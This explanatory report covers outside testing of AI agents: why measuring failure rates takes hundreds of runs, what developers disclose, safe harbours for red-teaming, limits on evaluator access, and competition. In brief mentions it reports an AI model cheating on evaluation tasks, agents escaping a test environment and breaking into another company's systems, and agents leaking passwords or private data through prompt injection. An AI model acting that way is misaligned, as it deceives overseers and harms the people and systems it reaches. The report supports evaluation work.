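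OpenAI chose the customers whose results appear in its launch announcement for the Agents API. Rasmus Wissmann of Long Lake, which builds agents for businesses from residential services to architecture, said that his company could now set up an agent in hours, but he didn't say how long it had taken before. Ciridae, whose agents became four times faster, had spent a long time trying to speed up its own system.

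An ordinary model API also lets developers write tools, set permissions and keep logs. Withholding only the managed service is therefore a small setback for a firm with good engineers and spare time, and a much larger one for a firm with neither. If the model API were withheld as well, neither firm could build the product.

### Why measuring a failure rate takes hundreds of runs

An agent may succeed at a task on one run and fail at it on the next. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five identical runs of one mid-range model on 32 coding test cases. The model passed 15 cases every time, failed one every time and gave inconsistent results on the other 16. The standard deviation of its overall quality score was less than one point out of 100, so anyone who looked only at the average would have missed the inconsistency.

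Some agents are much less consistent than others. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that, across 50 repeated tasks, the share with varying results ranged from 18% for one model to 46% for another. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) distinguishes an agent's average success rate from the share of tasks on which it succeeds every time. The bakery firm cares about the second figure because even rare failures add up. If its agent fails in 1% of runs, independently each time, a baker with one run a week has a 41% chance of at least one failure in a year.

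To find such a failure before customers do, a tester has to repeat the task many times. If a failure occurs in a share *p* of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent runs is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is 1%, 50 runs give only a 39% chance of seeing the failure, and 300 runs give a 95% chance. The last column of the table is based on 40 requests a month, the limit for Plus subscribers in ChatGPT's former agent mode.

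| Failure rate | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it once | Time at 40 runs a month |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | About three weeks |
| 1% | 299 | Seven and a half months |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | Over six years |

Seeing a failure once doesn't reveal how common it is. To estimate a 1% failure rate to within half a percentage point, a tester needs about 1,500 runs. Comparing two agents can take more, and the number of runs needed quadruples when the difference between them halves. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a study of a 500-task coding benchmark in which detecting a two-point improvement took about nine runs of the whole benchmark and detecting a one-point improvement took about 36.

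Testing an agent 300 times through a chat window would take seven and a half months. The provider may well replace the model in that time, and the tester would then be averaging the results of two different agents. ChatGPT's hourly scheduled tasks shorten the 300 runs to less than two weeks, but the tester still can't change the provider's system message to see how it affects the results. With an API, a program can start the runs in parallel, choose the model by name and save every step.

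The saved steps matter as much as the number of runs. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives an example from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had cheated in some of its successful runs, and excluding those runs lowered the estimate to about six hours. A tester who had kept only the scores would have published the higher figure. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends that test reports state how complete each run's record is, how often errors occur and how serious they are.

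### What companies disclose about their agents

Outsiders would have less need to run their own tests if companies published theirs. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records what the developers of 30 widely used agents had made public by 31 December 2025. The researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, from its price to its emergency stop, using documentation, websites, demos and published papers, but ran no tests. Each company had four weeks to correct its entry, and only four companies offered substantive comments.

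Eight of the fields covered safety, evaluation and social impact. Across the 30 agents, the researchers found no public information for 135 of these 240 entries. They found no internal safety results for 25 agents and no information about outside testing for 23. Only four agents had their own system cards: ChatGPT agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The others had at best documents about the underlying model, which can't show how an agent behaves once it has tools, memory and permission to act.

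Enterprise products, which businesses build on, had the widest gaps, lacking 66% of the safety information compared with 44% for chat products. Claude Code was the only agent with some information in all eight fields.

A company with an empty field may have run tests and kept the results private. But customers choosing an agent can't use those results, so for most of these products they have to run tests themselves or pay somebody else to do it. The Index also leaves out agents for a single trade, such as legal work, and it predates OpenAI's Agents API.

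### Permission to test

API access lets researchers run repeated tests, but not all of those tests are allowed. In the provider's monitoring, a researcher who tries to trick an agent into stealing a password looks like a criminal, and the provider may close the account. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposes that AI companies make a legal commitment that would protect good-faith research from lawsuits and a technical one that would protect it from account termination. It also says companies shouldn't have sole discretion to decide who is acting in good faith.

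More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support. A year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reported that none of seven leading developers offered comprehensive protection for third-party research, and that their terms of service often prohibited it.

Progress since then has been mostly legal. In January, HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes that reward people for reporting security flaws, introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action against good-faith testers. However, companies must opt in to it, whereas HackerOne's older safe harbour for ordinary security research is on by default. Adopting the AI version doesn't expand the range of products a company lets people test, and HackerOne's explanation of the terms doesn't mention closed accounts.

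OpenAI and Anthropic have kept tighter control of their own programmes, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. Anthropic asks testers to do only what they need to prove that a flaw exists. This rule fits agents badly, because one run can prove that an agent sometimes leaks a password, but finding out how often takes hundreds of runs. The rule is sensible for a hole in a website, which one attempt can prove.

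OpenAI's rules have a similar gap. The safety bug bounty that OpenAI (2026) opened in March accepts reports of prompt injection only if the attack works at least half the time, and it excludes jailbreaks. The 50% threshold spares OpenAI's staff from chasing reports they can't reproduce, but it also excludes an injection that works in 1% of runs. If the agents at all 300 bakeries encountered that injection every Monday, it would compromise about three bakeries each week.

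OpenAI also gives researchers up to $1,000 in API credits, enough for 300 runs if each costs no more than $3.33. The company reviews applications every three months. Recipients must follow the ordinary usage policies and must appeal if they lose access by mistake. In April, OpenAI (2026) announced a safety fellowship that covers agent oversight, among other subjects. Fellows get a stipend, computing support and API credits but no access to internal systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship*.

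### What invited evaluators can and can't see

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated three kinds of audit, varying the auditor's access to the model's internal workings, the number of queries and the computing power. Extra queries and computing power helped more than deeper access in measuring whether a model treated two groups differently. But the auditor needed to see inside the model to catch a developer who passed off the model's answer to one question as its answer to another. The first two experiments used small models built for the purpose and the third used chat models, so the results may not carry over to agents. They suggest that an auditor with a large query budget and an ordinary API can settle some questions but not others. The researchers acknowledge that even this much access can help a rival copy a model or an attacker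 break its safeguards.

Only the company can grant deeper access, and it can set the terms. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, three outside researchers investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that they worked from seven agreed questions, couldn't query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI remove non-public information from their report.

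Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September 2026 to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". In December, Apollo Research said that OpenAI had narrowed its four-month pilot to "one part of one model's training" (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). OpenAI said Apollo would get models, training records, monitoring information and staff support. Anthropic granted METR employee-level access to internal systems in October (Abdullahi, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, 2026).

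Government testers also depend on AI companies' willingness to give them access. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported in September that the two companies would not let the UK's AI Security Institute test new models. The institute published its tests of two Astra models in December, so the refusal was either partial or short-lived.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines the same dependence at less wealthy institutions. In a 2025 joint exercise on AI agents, Kenya's AI safety institute wrote tasks about fraud and phishing, but the records don't show it running any models. Across 12 African evaluation projects, teams that designed a test without controlling the computing, money and model access behind it were at most partly independent. The paper counts free credits as only partial control because the provider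 can withdraw them. A provider can also withdraw a public API, but researchers can pay to use it without being invited.

### When the API isn't the product

A researcher who tests a model through an API may learn little about the chat product that most people use, because the product has a different harness and different safeguards. OpenAI warns evaluators about this. GPT-5.5 did better in the company's hacking tests when the harness summarised earlier steps as the record grew, so a test with a simpler harness would have underestimated the model's hacking ability. OpenAI now asks evaluators who measure its models' abilities to run at least one baseline through Codex.

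A managed agent API reduces this problem, but its system message and confirmations still differ from ChatGPT's. An agent that sends private data to a stranger in 3% of API runs could do so much less often in ChatGPT. The researcher could use the API to find the failure and then repeat the case in ChatGPT by hand. Thirty attempts would be too few to measure a 3% rate but enough to notice whether ChatGPT usually stops and asks for confirmation.

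### Finding flaws and repairing them

Defenders want an agent to search their own systems for flaws before an attacker's agent does. GPT-6.2 Astra's successful break-ins in the UK institute's test had a median price of $168. At that price, a company could have its own network attacked and find its weaknesses. In February 2026, OpenAI promised $10 million in API credits to teams with a record of finding and fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure. That would pay for about 59,500 attempts at $168 each.

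But the $10 million measures OpenAI's spending, and the announcement sets no target for flaws repaired. Finding a flaw protects nobody until somebody writes a fix, checks it and delivers it to users, and the Firefox case shows that an attacker can use the delay. The 2026 measurements are much better at showing how well agents break in than how many repairs their work leads to. A grant programme could help by publishing the number of confirmed flaws, the number fixed and the time each fix took.

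An API is also not always necessary. Andrew MacPherson found the React flaws with the command-line version of Codex. The need for an API grows with the number of systems. One person can examine a single toolkit from a terminal, but a team that maintains 400 software packages needs a program that checks each package after every change and sorts the results.

In June 2026, the US government restricted access much more tightly. Anthropic took its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models offline after a directive barred foreign nationals from using them, and security experts urged the government to relent, according to *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models* (Poireault, 2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that two weeks later Anthropic could offer Mythos 5 again to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure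 providers. Two weeks is too short to show how many repairs the ban delayed, but the government's decision to readmit defenders first suggests that it considered their access important.

Restrictions can also lead defenders to switch models. Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026) describes security researchers leaving locked-down American models for open ones, some of them Chinese.

### Competition

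OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell agents and also sell models to companies with competing agents. Such a provider could keep its best harness for its own products or make its managed service hard to leave.

The French competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, addressed these concerns in *AI agents*, an opinion issued in July 2026. It put the three companies' combined share of the market at more than 84%. It found that entering the agent business is easier than training a model, but that firms building on another company's model depend on that company technically and contractually. It also warned that large companies might favour their own services, and that stored histories make it harder to switch agents. It proposed interoperability, portable data and open standards as remedies. The opinion is not binding and doesn't accuse any company of breaking the law.

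Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 agents in the Index relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, and that 23 were fully closed products. Nine let customers choose among models from different providers, which limits dependence on any one provider.

European enforcement has so far dealt with AI companies' access to other companies' platforms. The European Commission opened a case in December 2025 over Meta's exclusion of rival AI assistants from WhatsApp. Meta then replaced the ban with a fee, which the Commission provisionally found might exclude rivals just as effectively, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood. By July 2026 the Commission had imposed interim measures to restore free access. Stephenson Harwood also reports that the Commission is seeking, in another proceeding, to give outside AI services the same access to Google's features as Gemini has. Neither case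 requires an AI company to let developers use its own agent.

The Agents API weakens the first concern in OpenAI's case, since developers now get the Codex harness too. The second concern remains, because developers who leave OpenAI can take their tools and instructions but have to move stored sessions and repeat all their tests with another harness and model.

Providers cite safety and cost to justify restrictions. *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities* (Goldman, 2026) reports that OpenAI held back full API access to GPT-5.3-Codex, which would have let people automate the model at scale. OpenAI called this a precaution and said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks. Anthropic cited limited capacity when it barred outside harnesses from its subscriptions. Both reasons can be genuine, and a regulator could check them by asking which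 safeguard is missing or whether the provider's own products face the same limits. If the provider has no good answer, a commercial motive becomes more likely.

### Open access or vetted access

Vetting works best when a provider can tell in advance who needs an ability and why. Hacking abilities fit this description, since a bank's security team can prove what it does and which network it defends. So do model internals and training records, which a company can't reasonably give to everyone. Axios noted in *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) that the offer doesn't meet AI researchers' request for such material, and that the companies withhold model weights to prevent misuse. Invited evaluators can use this material under supervision if a contract settles the scope and their right to publish before they start.

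Vetting in advance is impractical for ordinary integrations. OpenAI couldn't have known that 300 bakeries would want to compare flour prices, and thoroughly checking every two-person startup would cost more than many of them will ever spend. Low limits and a payment record are enough at first, and the provider can ask for more information when a customer wants to email thousands of strangers.

Research into everyday failures also needs open access. A company is unlikely to invite a researcher whose findings would embarrass it, but with open access that researcher can buy 300 runs and publish the result. Tests that attack the safeguards need an arrangement between open and invitation-only access. The researcher could register the project, and the provider could promise to keep the account open while continuing to monitor it.

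Vetting works worst for developers of competing products, because a company with a new coding agent would have to ask permission from OpenAI, which sells its own coding agent, Codex. Published criteria and a deadline for decisions would make the process less unfair, but the applicant would still have to show its plans to a rival.
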